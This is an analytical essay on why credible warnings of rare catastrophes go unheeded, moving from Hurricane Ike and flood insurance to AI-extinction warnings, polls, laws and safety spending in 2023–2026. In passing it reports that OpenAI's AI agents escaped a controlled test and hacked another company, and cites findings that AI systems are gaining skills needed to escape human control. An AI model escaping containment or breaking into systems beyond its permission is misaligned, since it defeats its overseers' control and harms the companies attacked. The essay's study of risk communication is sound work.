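# Why credible warnings of low-probability catastrophe go unheeded, and what this implies for AI risk

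## What a credible warning is and when it counts as unheeded

People, firms and governments often leave themselves exposed to rare disasters that experts have warned them about. Homeowners on flood plains go without flood insurance, and cities put off building sea defences for decades. Economists and psychologists have studied this behaviour mainly in floods, earthquakes and hurricanes. Some prominent researchers now warn of an AI catastrophe, in which AI systems or their misuse cause mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. People disagree about whether the world is neglecting these warnings or discounting them for good reasons.

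The disaster research deals with what Kunreuther and Meyer (2020), in *Role of Heuristics and Biases in Decision-making for Low Probability Events*, call low-probability, high-consequence events, which are unlikely in any one year but would cause very large losses if they happened. Protective investment is the money or effort people spend, or the benefits they give up, in advance to make such a disaster less likely or reduce the losses from it. It includes insurance.

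### Hurricane Ike

Hurricane Ike came ashore at Galveston, Texas, on 13 September 2008. Galveston had more reason than most towns to take storms seriously, because a hurricane in 1900 had arrived with no urgent warning and killed more than 8,000 people there. The city afterwards built a seawall 17 feet high. Robert Meyer and Howard Kunreuther of the Wharton School write in *6 Reasons We Aren't Prepared for Disasters* (Insurance Thought Leadership) that satellites, aircraft and radar tracked Ike for more than a week while the media urged people on the coast to leave.

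The US National Hurricane Center's official account is *Tropical Cyclone Report Hurricane Ike* (Berg, 2009). On 8 September, with Ike still off southern Cuba, the Center forecast landfall just south of Galveston Bay five days later. Many computer models then moved the track down the coast towards Corpus Christi and Brownsville, before it gradually shifted back north. The Center issued a hurricane watch on 10 September, earlier than usual, because it expected the sea to rise well before the wind arrived. The National Weather Service then warned that people in smaller buildings in some areas "may face certain death", as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Citing faith and fate, some plan to ride out Ike*.

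More than a million people evacuated before Hurricane Ike. Authorities in four counties estimated that roughly 140,000 others ignored mandatory evacuation orders, according to MPR News' *Ike roars ashore in Galveston, Texas* (2008). Estimates for Galveston differ. City officials thought 40% of the 57,000 residents had stayed, according to the Bend Bulletin's *A million flee as Ike hits coast of Texas* (2008). The county's emergency coordinator told reporters that 80% had left and a little over 11,000 remained, according to the television station ABC13. Officials made these rough estimates as the storm approached.

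Forecasts of Ike came too late for homeowners to buy flood insurance. *Facts Challenge Myths About Flood Insurance* (2008), from the US disaster agency FEMA, explains that cover under the federal flood insurance programme, which dates from 1968, starts only after a 30-day wait. Ike had existed for twelve days when it hit Texas. The relevant warning for insurance was the much older one that this coast floods, yet only 39% of the homeowners who suffered flood losses had a policy. Texas was not unusual. Issues in Science and Technology's *People Get Ready* reports that when northern Vermont flooded in 1998, 84% of homeowners in flood-prone areas had no flood insurance, although 45% of those uninsured owners were required to carry it under the terms of a federally backed mortgage.

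Accounts of the damage conflict on some points. Meyer and Kunreuther write that the sea breached the wall. Berg reports that the wall protected much of the city from the Gulf, and that the water came in from the bay behind the city. The neighbouring Bolivar Peninsula had no wall. According to the preliminary count in FEMA (2020), the storm destroyed about 3,600 of the peninsula's 5,900 buildings and left only 100 with little or no damage. Berg counts 21 direct deaths in Texas, Louisiana and Arkansas, and as many as 64 indirect deaths in Texas. Berg puts the damage in the three states at about $29.5 billion, twice Meyer and Kunreuther's figure.

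Meyer and Kunreuther call almost all of this loss needless. That is plausible for the direct deaths. Ike had struck Cuba a few days earlier as a much stronger storm, and Cuba evacuated 2.6 million people, about 23% of its population. Seven people died there as a direct result of the storm. But it damaged 323,800 Cuban homes. Evacuation does little to protect houses, which need walls, stilts or stronger roofs built years in advance.

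Public Health Watch (2026) reports that Galveston's "Ike Dike", a planned system of barriers, gates and dunes, will cost nearly $35 billion and is 20 to 30 years from completion. The delay may not be neglect, because the price is of the same order as the damage from Hurricane Ike, and whether the dike is worth the money depends on how often such storms come.

### Expected loss

The standard way to combine probability and damage is to calculate the expected loss, which is the probability of an event multiplied by the loss it would cause. If a house has a 1% chance each year of a flood that would do $100,000 of damage, the expected loss is 0.01 × $100,000, or $1,000 a year. This is an average. The owner loses nothing in nearly all years and $100,000 in about one year in a hundred.

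An owner deciding whether to buy protection should compare its price with the expected loss of $1,000 a year. Full insurance at $800 a year would be cheap. At $1,300 it would cost more than the expected loss, but many owners would still be sensible to buy it, because $100,000 may be most of what they have and a steady bill is easier to bear than ruin. At $5,000 most would be right to refuse. The same comparison applies to repairs. Suppose raising the wiring and the boiler costs $6,000 once and would cut the flood damage from $100,000 to $40,000. The expected loss would fall from $1,000 to $400 a year, so the repair would pay for itself in ten years, ignoring interest.

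All of this depends on the probability the owner accepts. An owner who puts the chance of a flood at one in a thousand calculates an expected loss of $100, so turning down the $800 policy is consistent with that estimate. A warning is an attempt to change the owner's estimate of the probability or the damage.

A warning is credible when it comes from people with relevant knowledge who give reasons and evidence that others can examine. It need not be certain or come true. The Hurricane Center's forecasts for Ike moved up and down hundreds of miles of coast, but they clearly meet this standard because the Center publishes its data and later its own errors. Three days ahead, its forecasts of Ike's position were off by 91 nautical miles on average, well below its usual error.

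A credible warning goes unheeded when the warned party takes less protection than its own beliefs and aims would justify. The owner who accepts the 1% risk, wants to keep the house and can afford the $800 policy, but does not buy it, has not heeded the warning. The standard does not require people to value safety as highly as the expert does.

### Four ways a warning fails

To work, a warning has to reach people, convince them, outweigh their other concerns and lead them to protect themselves in a way that fits the danger. It can fail at any of these steps, and there were examples of each failure during Hurricane Ike. The best source is *Storm Surge and "Certain Death"* (Morss and Hayden, 2010), which reports interviews with 49 residents of the Texas coast, conducted about five weeks after landfall.

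*We only talked to survivors* (2011), a note from UCAR, the consortium that runs the researchers' institute, reports that close to 30% of the interviewees said the "certain death" statement had not reached them. These residents did not neglect the warning, because the failure was in its delivery.

Others heard the statement and did not believe it. UCAR's *After the storm* (2011) reports that several called it "overblown" or "ridiculous", and one man said it made him stay to prove it wrong. About 20% of the interviewees said the same statement had helped them decide to go. Disbelief is a harder case for the definition of "unheeded" because it can be consistent with a person's other beliefs, as when they doubt a forecaster with a bad record. It is inconsistent when they trust hurricane forecasts in general but exempt their own street for no reason they could give.

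People can also believe a warning and still give it low priority. Clarence Romas, a handyman in Galveston, told the Los Angeles Times that the warning put "a little fear in my heart", but he still planned to ride out the storm in a downstairs apartment. Similarly, a homeowner may agree that the river will flood one day but never get round to calling an insurer.

Finally, people can act on a warning but do too little. Most interviewees knew that Ike was dangerous and followed it closely, yet many prepared mainly for wind, and the water took them by surprise. The official scale may have contributed, because it ranks hurricanes by wind speed and Ike was only a Category 2. A number of interviewees thought the category had not conveyed the danger. Other residents meant to drive out if things got bad. On Bolivar that plan could not work, because the rising sea cut the road the day before landfall.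 Several of the dead there had stayed after the first evacuation orders and then found no way out.

Forty-nine interviews cannot show how common each failure was across the coast. They also leave out the people for whom the warning failed worst, as Mary Hayden acknowledged in the remark that gave the UCAR note its title. They do establish that the failures are distinct and need different remedies, since a louder siren would not help someone who heard the first one and dismissed it.

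### When the cost of acting is higher

Some people fully understand a warning and reasonably decide that the burden of acting on it would outweigh the benefit. To an outside observer, they look the same as people who ignored the warning.

Three years before Ike, more than 3 million Texans fled Hurricane Rita. The Texas Tribune's *Will Another Traffic Nightmare Precede the Next Big Storm?* (2015) reports that the state linked 139 deaths to Rita, 73 of them before the storm reached Texas, including 23 in a bus fire and ten from heat. If the evacuation caused all 73, leaving carried a roughly 1 in 40,000 risk of death. A person in a solid house well inland may run less risk than that by staying. Houston's officials reasoned similarly in 2008 when they asked most residents away from the bay to stay home and keep the roads clear. On Bolivar, where the water stood at least ten feet deep over most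 of the land during Ike, everyone who stayed ran a greater risk than that of leaving.

Residents made the same comparison for themselves. *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* (*Natural Hazards Review*, 2016) matched people who left Galveston with neighbours who stayed. Those who stayed rated the storm as less of a threat than getting caught in traffic, and cited sturdy houses, earlier storms they had come through and property they wanted to guard. They weighed reasons for staying against reasons for leaving, but some of their information was poor. Several found the flooding worse than they had expected, and traffic had improved since Rita, when evacuees spent an average of 18 to 24 hours on the road, compared with six to eight for Ike. Some people also had nowhere to go and no way to leave, as Live Science's *Why People Ignore Hurricane Evacuation Warnings* notes, and may have stayed despite fully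 believing the warning.

Whether people ignored a warning they should have acted on depends on what they knew and what protection would have cost them, not on what happened next. The owner who turned down flood insurance at $5,000 a year made a sound choice, even if the house floods in the spring. The owner who never thought about floods and had thirty dry years was careless and lucky. A disaster after a warning shows that the danger was real, but not that the people it hit were wrong to leave the warning unheeded.

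The reverse mistake is to treat the absence of a disaster as proof that the warning was wrong. If a warning of a 1% yearly risk is accurate, nothing will happen in about 99 years out of 100. Before Ike, forecasters warned of a surge of up to 25 feet, but the first gauge reading at Galveston was 11 feet, about half the prediction for the city. A resident who had fled because of the higher figure might have felt misled. But the surge reached 15 to 20 feet across the mouth of the bay, on Bolivar, and a landfall slightly further down the coast would probably have brought that water to the city. The fair test of a warning is the quality of its reasons and, where there is one, the forecaster's record over many warnings, since a single outcome adds little to either.

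### Six biases, and incentives

Where people do fall short of their own beliefs and aims, the usual explanation is a set of systematic errors in judgement. Meyer and Kunreuther, in *The Ostrich Paradox* (2017), name six:

- Myopia: people count costs and benefits over too short a period, so the price of storm shutters today outweighs years of safety.
- Amnesia: people forget past disasters too quickly and let their insurance lapse.
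- Optimism: people underestimate the chance that a loss will happen to them.
- Inertia: people who are unsure keep things as they are, or take the default, which is the option that applies if nobody chooses.
- Simplification: people attend to only some of the relevant facts, for instance that a flood is unlikely but not how much it would destroy.
- Herding: people copy their neighbours, including neighbours who have done nothing.

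Meyer told Wharton Magazine that optimism is the most fundamental of the six biases, but that their importance varies with the situation. The two also used the list to build a planning procedure, the behavioural risk audit, which pairs each bias with a remedy. The list classifies errors but does not measure them. Almost any of the six could explain why a house on the Texas coast was uninsured, so a case like Ike cannot show which one was responsible. Identifying the cause takes studies that change one thing at a time and count how many people then protect themselves.

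Incentives can also lead people to ignore a warning, even when no bias is involved. A builder who will sell a beach house before the next hurricane pays for none of the flood damage, so may choose cheap foundations even while judging the risk accurately.

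## The warnings about AI catastrophe and the response to them

Many people who warn of an AI catastrophe work or have worked for the companies that build AI systems. They know those systems better than outsiders do, though some critics suspect that their warnings are marketing.

### The warnings, 2023 to 2026

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI research. The statement gave no probability or date and proposed no measures, so it is hard to say what heeding it would have involved.

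In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a more specific warning, the Statement on Superintelligence. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and the public strongly supported developing it. Hinton and Bengio signed again, joined by Steve Bannon and Prince Harry, but the heads of the leading AI companies did not sign.

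Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, the field's closest equivalent to the UN climate panel's assessments. More than 100 experts contributed to its second edition, published in February 2026. They wrote that AI systems at the time could not yet escape human control but were getting better at the skills they would need to do so, and that experts disagree widely about how likely a loss of control is.

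The warnings became blunter in September 2026, a few weeks after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked another company. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had helped train models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly agreed the next day. *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction*, a blog essay by SmarterArticles (2026), quotes Hubinger as writing, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans." Hubinger put the chance at more than 10% within a decade, a figure that Lange (2026) also reported for Reuters in *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Hubinger added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, or making it reliably act as people intend.

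Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on 12 September arguing that the industry should deliberately pace the growth of AI capabilities. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk endorsed it. But Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told the Guardian that scenarios of AI catastrophe distract from real problems.

Hubinger's warning is credible in the sense used here, because he has the relevant knowledge and Anthropic publishes much of the research behind the worry. His number is less credible, because it is a personal judgement and nobody can have a track record of forecasting human extinction as the Hurricane Center has for storms. Spread evenly over ten years, a 10% risk is about 1% a year, the same as the flood risk of the homeowner who could insure for $800.

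### What experts estimate

Experts surveyed about the risk have typically given lower figures than Hubinger's, though their answers vary widely. In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. It asked some of them how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 5%, but the mean was about 16% because a minority gave very high numbers.

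AI Impacts asked other respondents how likely the same outcome was as a result of people's inability to control advanced AI, and their median answer was 10%. An outcome cannot be more likely from one cause than from all causes combined, so many of these researchers probably had no settled estimate and were responding partly to the wording.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, AI specialists and superforecasters (people with an excellent record on shorter-range questions) spent months debating their estimates. The specialists ended with a median estimate of 3% for extinction caused by AI by 2100, and the superforecasters with 0.38%. The debate barely narrowed the gap. Both exercises predate the present generation of AI systems, so they are poor evidence of what the same people would answer in December 2026.

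Despite the disagreement, both estimates would justify a very large protective investment, provided that the investment reduced the risk. With roughly 8 billion people alive, a 10% chance of extinction has an expected loss of 800 million lives, and a 0.38% chance has one of about 30 million. Someone who puts the chance at one in a billion gets an expected loss of eight lives, and can consistently do nothing.

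### What the public believes

Most Americans had heard the September warnings. Lange reports that in a Reuters/Ipsos online poll of 1,277 adults, conducted over the four days to 20 September, 69% had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown.

Several pollsters have asked Americans about the danger AI poses to humanity itself, but their questions differ enough in wording to matter. The main sources are Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), SmarterArticles for the Politico and Yahoo News polls, and, for a later Reuters/Ipsos poll, the Taiwanese report *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (商傳媒, 2026).

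| Poll and sample | What it asked | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov for Yahoo News, October 2025, 1,770 adults | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| Public First for Politico, 13–15 September 2026, 2,064 adults | How great the risk is that advanced AI will someday destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September 2026, 1,202 adults | How concerned people are that future AI systems could threaten human survival | 38% very, 35% somewhat, 25% not so concerned or not at all |
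| Reuters/Ipsos, six days to 5 October 2026, registered voters | Whether people worry that AI could get out of control and endanger humanity's future | 62% worried |

Quinnipiac's 73% is the most quoted of these figures and the easiest to overinterpret, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% can truthfully be "somewhat concerned". Public First used a stricter scale, on which 37% chose "significant" or "almost certain". YouGov's result is strange if respondents meant "likely" literally, since the word ordinarily means more than even odds, far above the typical AI researcher's estimate or the 10% that Hubinger gave as a minimum. Either way, the polls give no sign that Americans as a whole rate the danger lower than the experts do.

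People also worry more about other AI dangers than about extinction by rogue machines. When Quinnipiac asked respondents to choose, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84% saw AI as a threat to American workers, according to International Business Times' *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (2026).

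On policy the majorities are large, and they cross party lines:

- Quinnipiac found that 86% support requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slows development, with 9% opposed. When Quinnipiac asked the same people a separate question about the pace of development, with four options, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down.
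- The Associated Press and the research centre NORC polled 2,140 adults on 24–28 September. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that 64% gave that answer, and that about 8 in 10 thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.
- Stricter regulation had the support of 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans in the October Reuters/Ipsos poll. In the September one, 55% called slowing AI development a good thing and 13% a bad thing.
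- CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and that they want to slow development but not stop it.

Respondents give up nothing by answering this way. The sacrifice in Quinnipiac's question is slower AI development, which most of the public would welcome anyway. Asking whether people would accept higher taxes or a weaker economy in exchange for safety would better test how much protection they want.

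### Where AI ranks among voters' concerns

AI ranks well below household costs as an election issue. When AP-NORC asked 1,119 adults on 8–12 October which issues were among the most important to their vote, 85% named the economy, 84% the cost of living, 69% health care, 64% the war with Iran and 35% AI (EconoTimes, 2026, *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms*). Other pollsters found the same order at the top. *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) reports that the economy was very important to 84% of registered voters in Pew's survey, and *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) lists Gallup's leading issues as the economy, health care and Iran.

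A third of the public is a substantial group, but people in the AP-NORC poll could name many issues. Far fewer people can be expected to name AI when they must choose only one. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reports that in the AP's election poll of about 80,000 voters, roughly 4 in 10 called the economy the most important issue facing the country and 3 in 10 the state of democracy, which leaves about 3 in 10 for all other issues, including AI.

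SmarterArticles goes further and argues that belief in the danger has almost no effect on behaviour. Some of its evidence is weak. It notes that AI was not among the 16 national worries in Gallup's March 2026 survey, but respondents cannot pick an item the pollster leaves off the list. It also cites a London march for AI safety that drew only about 300 people. The march took place in February, more than six months before Coxon resigned, so its turnout cannot measure the response to the September warnings.

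AI became an issue in the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, mostly for reasons other than catastrophe. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and governors' races with paid advertising about holding technology companies to account, against two such advertisements between 2020 and 2024. The group campaigns against the power of large technology companies, so it has an interest in a high count. It found that the advertising most often linked those companies and their data centres to the cost of living or to corruption in Washington. Some candidates warned of AI's dangers, but this was less common.

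Democrats won control of Congress in the 2026 midterms, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits opposition to data centres with helping to shape key races. *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) reports that large majorities of voters opposed building data centres in their own communities. The AI industry had funded super PACs, campaign groups that can spend without limit, and *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans they backed lost. The defeats were not a clear verdict on AI, because President Trump's approval rating stood at 32% in a September poll and Republicans would have struggled even if data centres had not been an issue.

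Opposition to data centres might still slow AI development and so reduce the risk of catastrophe, even when people are objecting to noise and electricity bills. But those people will be satisfied when the company builds somewhere else.

### Binding rules and declarations

Three laws deal directly with severe risks from the most advanced AI. The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks" and report serious incidents, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, follow what they publish, and report critical safety incidents. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, and it takes effect in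 January 2027.

These laws mainly require companies to look for dangers and disclose them, which is useful but does not by itself reduce the dangers. None limits how capable a system a company may train, although the EU's regulators have some power to restrict a model that poses a serious risk.

The US federal government has passed nothing comparable. On 3 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence and pause development of the most advanced models, with penalties modelled on those for illegal nuclear weapons work. In one poll, 68% of voters supported it, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026). But 商傳媒 reported in October that Congress had passed no bill regulating AI and was unlikely to act before the midterms. Around the end of September Trump announced that several leading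 developers had accepted voluntary safety principles, including independent audits. The agreements specified no consequences for companies that ignored them.

In November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the call sets no deadlines or shared limits on risk, and that the US, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Two weeks later António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, asked countries to agree on a global framework within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI, which Britain will pursue when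 it chairs the G20 in 2027. As of December 2026, none of these three initiatives requires companies to do anything differently, though they may still matter because treaties often begin as declarations.

### Spending on safety

Spending would be the most direct measure of protective investment, but the figures are poor. The leading companies do not publish what they spend on safety separately from their other research, and the two are hard to separate because training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell. Private investment in AI in the US was about $109 billion in 2024, according to Stanford University's AI Index. Early in 2025 Open Philanthropy, one of the largest charitable funders of AI safety, offered about $40 million in grants for technical safety research, or about $1 for every $2,700 of that investment. The true gap is smaller by an unknown amount,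 because this comparison leaves out the companies' own safety teams and government institutes.

The Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University estimated that about 2% of AI research published between 2017 and 2022 concerned safety. In 2023, the heads of three leading AI companies endorsed the view that preventing extinction from AI deserves the same priority as preventing nuclear war. The low share of safety research is hard to reconcile with that view, but it does not prove neglect, since nobody knows what the right share would be.

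### Which failure fits whom

The warnings reached the American public, and most people found them at least partly convincing but put grocery prices, health care and a war first. "Unheeded" is too strong a word for this response, although it resembles that of Clarence Romas in Galveston, who felt some fear but stayed in a downstairs apartment. A homeowner can buy flood insurance that pays out whatever the neighbours do, but nobody can buy that kind of protection from an AI catastrophe. A voter can only support candidates who might act, and Ortutay and Sanders report that about 4 in 10 Americans trust neither party on AI. Someone who fears extinction but votes on the cost of living may have judged that their vote can make a difference there.

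Governments and legislators have responded differently to the warnings. Trump does not believe them. Asked on 11 September about the risk of extinction, he replied that it was no concern and that the danger lay in failing to win at AI. Opposing a slowdown is consistent with that view, so whether he is making a mistake depends on whether he has good grounds for it. Lawmakers in Brussels, Sacramento and Albany have acted, though it is unclear whether disclosure rules are adequate for a danger of this size. Members of Congress who accept the danger but have not acted come closer to leaving the warning unheeded. Three months is little time to respond to the warnings of September 2026, especially with the House in recess until November, but these members have had more than three years to respond to the 2023 statement.

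The AI companies are the clearest case of warnings going unheeded, because their own leaders and researchers issued the warnings and many of them believe them. The companies have published safety plans, accepted voluntary principles and endorsed a slower pace. Yet Anthropic continued to develop more capable models while a senior safety researcher there put the chance of human extinction above 10% and acknowledged that the company had no plan for aligning superintelligence. Its best defence is that if one company slowed down alone, less careful rivals would take the lead and the danger would be as great as before. That may excuse an individual company, but not the industry as a whole, because its leaders have publicly agreed that the pace should slow.

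## Why people hesitate to warn and why they are doubted

Someone who correctly warns of a 5% risk will look wrong 19 times out of 20. Even an expert who gives accurate warnings about thirteen unrelated 5% risks over a career has about a 51% chance (0.95^13) of never seeing one come true. Each time the event doesn't happen, the money people spent on protection will look wasted, and they can blame the expert who warned them.

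An expert who foresees this may decide to keep quiet. Listeners can find it hard to tell a sound warning, when it is made, from the false alarms of cranks and salespeople.

### Experiments on the reluctance to warn

The main evidence that fear of blame discourages warnings comes from *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024), which reports ten studies with 5,342 participants. In the first, 397 Americans imagined that they were experts on biological risks and believed there was a 5% chance of a dangerous new virus emerging within three years. The virus would kill millions if it emerged, but they could warn society and recommend spending $10 billion on a vaccine that would prevent all the harm.

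A warning was clearly justified. Even if "millions" means only two million deaths, the expected loss is 100,000 lives, so the vaccine would cost $100,000 per life saved on average. US regulators value a life at roughly a hundred times that.

The researchers told half the participants that everyone would know who had given the warning, and the other half that they would stay anonymous. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average likelihood of warning was 4.56 in the public group and 5.25 in the anonymous group. Concern about blame averaged 4.12 in the public group and 2.90 in the anonymous group. Fear of blame therefore made people less willing to warn, but the public group's average likelihood of warning was still above the midpoint of 4.

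The next study tested whether the reluctance is greater for unlikely risks. Caviola and colleagues asked 539 Americans to imagine a possible storm. Some read that it had a 1% chance of killing 100 million people, others that it had a 99% chance of killing one million. The expected losses are almost equal, at 1,000,000 and 990,000 lives. Participants would warn under their own names unless they gave up a quarter of a month's income to do it anonymously. On average, they were more willing to pay when the storm was unlikely (3.67, compared with 3.24 for the likely storm) and more afraid of blame (4.39, compared with 3.65). The 381 Chinese participants who took a Mandarin version were more willing to pay than the Americans for both storms.

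A weakness of this design is that the researchers had to change the death toll along with the probability to keep the expected loss equal. Some participants may have wanted anonymity because a prediction of 100 million deaths sounds outlandish at any probability.

People whose work involves real warnings answered in a similar way:

- Elected local officials in the US, 498 of them, imagined that they alone knew of a threat to their municipality's revenue, either a 1% chance of losing $100 million or a 99% chance of losing $1 million. They could sign a newspaper article about it or publish it anonymously. They favoured anonymity more for the unlikely loss. The averages were 3.87 for the unlikely loss and 4.14 for the likely one on a five-point scale, which fits that finding only if higher scores mean more willingness to sign. On that reading most officials leaned towards signing in both cases.
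- AI researchers, 500 authors of papers at leading machine learning conferences, imagined warning society and the government about two risks from advanced AI that were equally important to prepare for. Their worry about criticism averaged 3.56 for the unlikely, severe risk and 2.96 for the likely, moderate one.

Caviola and colleagues also found that the fear is partly accurate. People judged the decision to warn as less justifiable when the disaster did not happen than when it did, even though the warner knew the same things in both cases. This is outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by its result instead of by what the person could have known. Judges and lawyers showed it too, although their work often requires them to assess conduct by what someone knew at the time.

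Kneer and Skoczeń's *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias* suggests how outcome bias might work. In ten experiments with 2,043 people, participants thought after a harmful outcome that the harm had been more probable all along, and so judged the person responsible more negligent. If an uneventful outcome has the reverse effect, people will conclude after three quiet years that the risk of a virus was never as high as 5%. But Kneer and Skoczeń studied blame for causing harm, so applying their results to warnings is a guess.

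*Crying wolf* still appears to be a working paper, and no other team seems to have repeated its studies. Its participants only imagined giving warnings, so their reputations were not at stake. Evidence from real scientists is consistent with its findings but less direct. Everyone interviewed for *Public backlash against science communicators* described or suspected self-censorship by other scientists, though it was seldom total or permanent. These scientists feared public hostility, which correct statements can provoke as easily as mistaken ones. Brysse and colleagues argued in 2013 that climate scientists may understate their estimates to avoid seeming alarmist. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) cites this argument when discussing how the same pressure could distort debate about AI.

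### What makes warning easier

Caviola and colleagues tested three conditions that might help, including stating the probability and having objective evidence. When a disaster did not happen, people found the warner more trustworthy and less blameworthy if the warning had said how likely it was. People were also more willing to warn when they had objective evidence. An astronomer who can point to an asteroid through a telescope, for example, does not have to ask anyone to trust a personal judgement.

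People were also much more willing to warn about an unlikely, large-scale risk if others had already done so, since they would share the blame. The researchers' simulation showed that this could start a cascade, in which the most worried or least cautious experts speak first and make it safer for others to follow. The warnings of September 2026 may have been such a cascade, since Hubinger backed Coxon within a day. But both had just seen OpenAI's agents hack another company, which alone could have prompted them to speak.

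Coxon was also far from the first to resign with a warning. Fortune (2026) compared Coxon's post, which drew more than 100 million views within days, with the nearly identical one that Jan Leike wrote on leaving OpenAI in May 2024, which drew 6.1 million. Mrinank Sharma's warning that "the world is in peril", made on leaving Anthropic in February 2026, drew about 1 million views in 48 hours. Leike's and Coxon's arguments were so similar that the strength of the argument cannot explain the sixteenfold difference in views between them.

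Two further remedies are only proposals. One is an anonymous channel that would publish experts' estimates, evidence and qualifications but not their names. The other is for institutions to regularly ask experts to list every risk they see, including unlikely ones, so that an expert who mentions one is answering a question rather than raising an alarm. Caviola and colleagues found that people say they would warn more readily if anonymous, but did not test a working system. They also assured participants that decision-makers would take anonymous warnings seriously. Real decision-makers might not, because they judge a warning partly by who gives it.

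Open letters partly serve as the anonymous channel. In June 2024 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which asked companies not to retaliate against staff who disclose risks. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports that about half the signers withheld their names. The named signers, and endorsements from Hinton, Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, gave readers some reason to trust the anonymous signers. They probably withheld their names because they feared retaliation from their employers more than the embarrassment of being wrong.

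### Telling a sound warner from a crank

Richard Clarke coordinated counter-terrorism at the White House and warned about al-Qaeda before the September 2001 attacks. He and R.P. Eddy wrote *Warnings* (2017) to help listeners decide which lone warners to take seriously. They studied seven disasters that someone had foreseen, including Hurricane Katrina, the Fukushima nuclear accident and Bernard Madoff's fraud, and used them to draw up a checklist called the Cassandra coefficient, after the prophetess in Greek myth whom nobody believed.

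The checklist covers the warning, the decision-makers, the warner and the critics. Good signs in a warner include proven expertise, reliance on data, a habit of questioning accepted views and a sense of personal responsibility. An abrasive manner is also common and should not count against the person. The other items are mostly reasons people might dismiss a true warning. The disaster may have no precedent or sound outlandish, nobody may be clearly responsible for preventing it, or the critics may have careers invested in the opposite view.

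Clarke and Eddy then applied the checklist to seven warnings that were still open, including one about AI. There they focused on Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher who co-founded the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute and had warned about superintelligence for more than a decade. His warning fits much of the checklist, since an AI catastrophe would be the first of its kind and sounds like science fiction, and no agency was responsible for preventing one in 2017. It was weaker on data and proven technical expertise, because he argued mainly from theory and had not built leading AI systems. Hinton and Bengio now meet the expertise test far better. The data have also improved, though an AI agent that breaks into a company's servers is still far from one that could kill everyone.

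Clarke and Eddy built the checklist from warners they already knew to be right. To learn whether the traits separate sound warners from cranks, they would also have needed to count the experts with the same traits who were wrong. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 lone warners are right, and that 45 of those 50 are experts who rely on data. If 60% of the 950 who are wrong (570 people) also fit that description, a warner who fits it has a 45 in 615 chance of being right, or about 7%. That is barely better than the 5% chance for lone warners as a whole. If only 10% of the wrong ones fit, the chance rises to about 32%. Nobody has counted the wrong warners who fit, so we don't know which figure is closer.

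Meredith Whitney, a bank analyst featured in the book, illustrates the problem. In 2007 she correctly warned that Citigroup was in trouble. In 2010 she predicted that 50 to 100 American local governments would soon make sizeable defaults on their debts, but no such wave of defaults followed. She had the same expertise and willingness to stand alone both times. The journalist Laurie Garrett, whom the book features for her warnings about pandemics, did look prescient three years after it was published. But that is one success, and many epidemiologists had given the same warning.

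The items about dismissal are even less help in judging whether a warning is true, because every false prophecy of an unheard-of disaster is also unprecedented and outlandish. A government can use these items to notice that it might be rejecting a warning for bad reasons, but it still has to examine the evidence to find out whether the warning is true.

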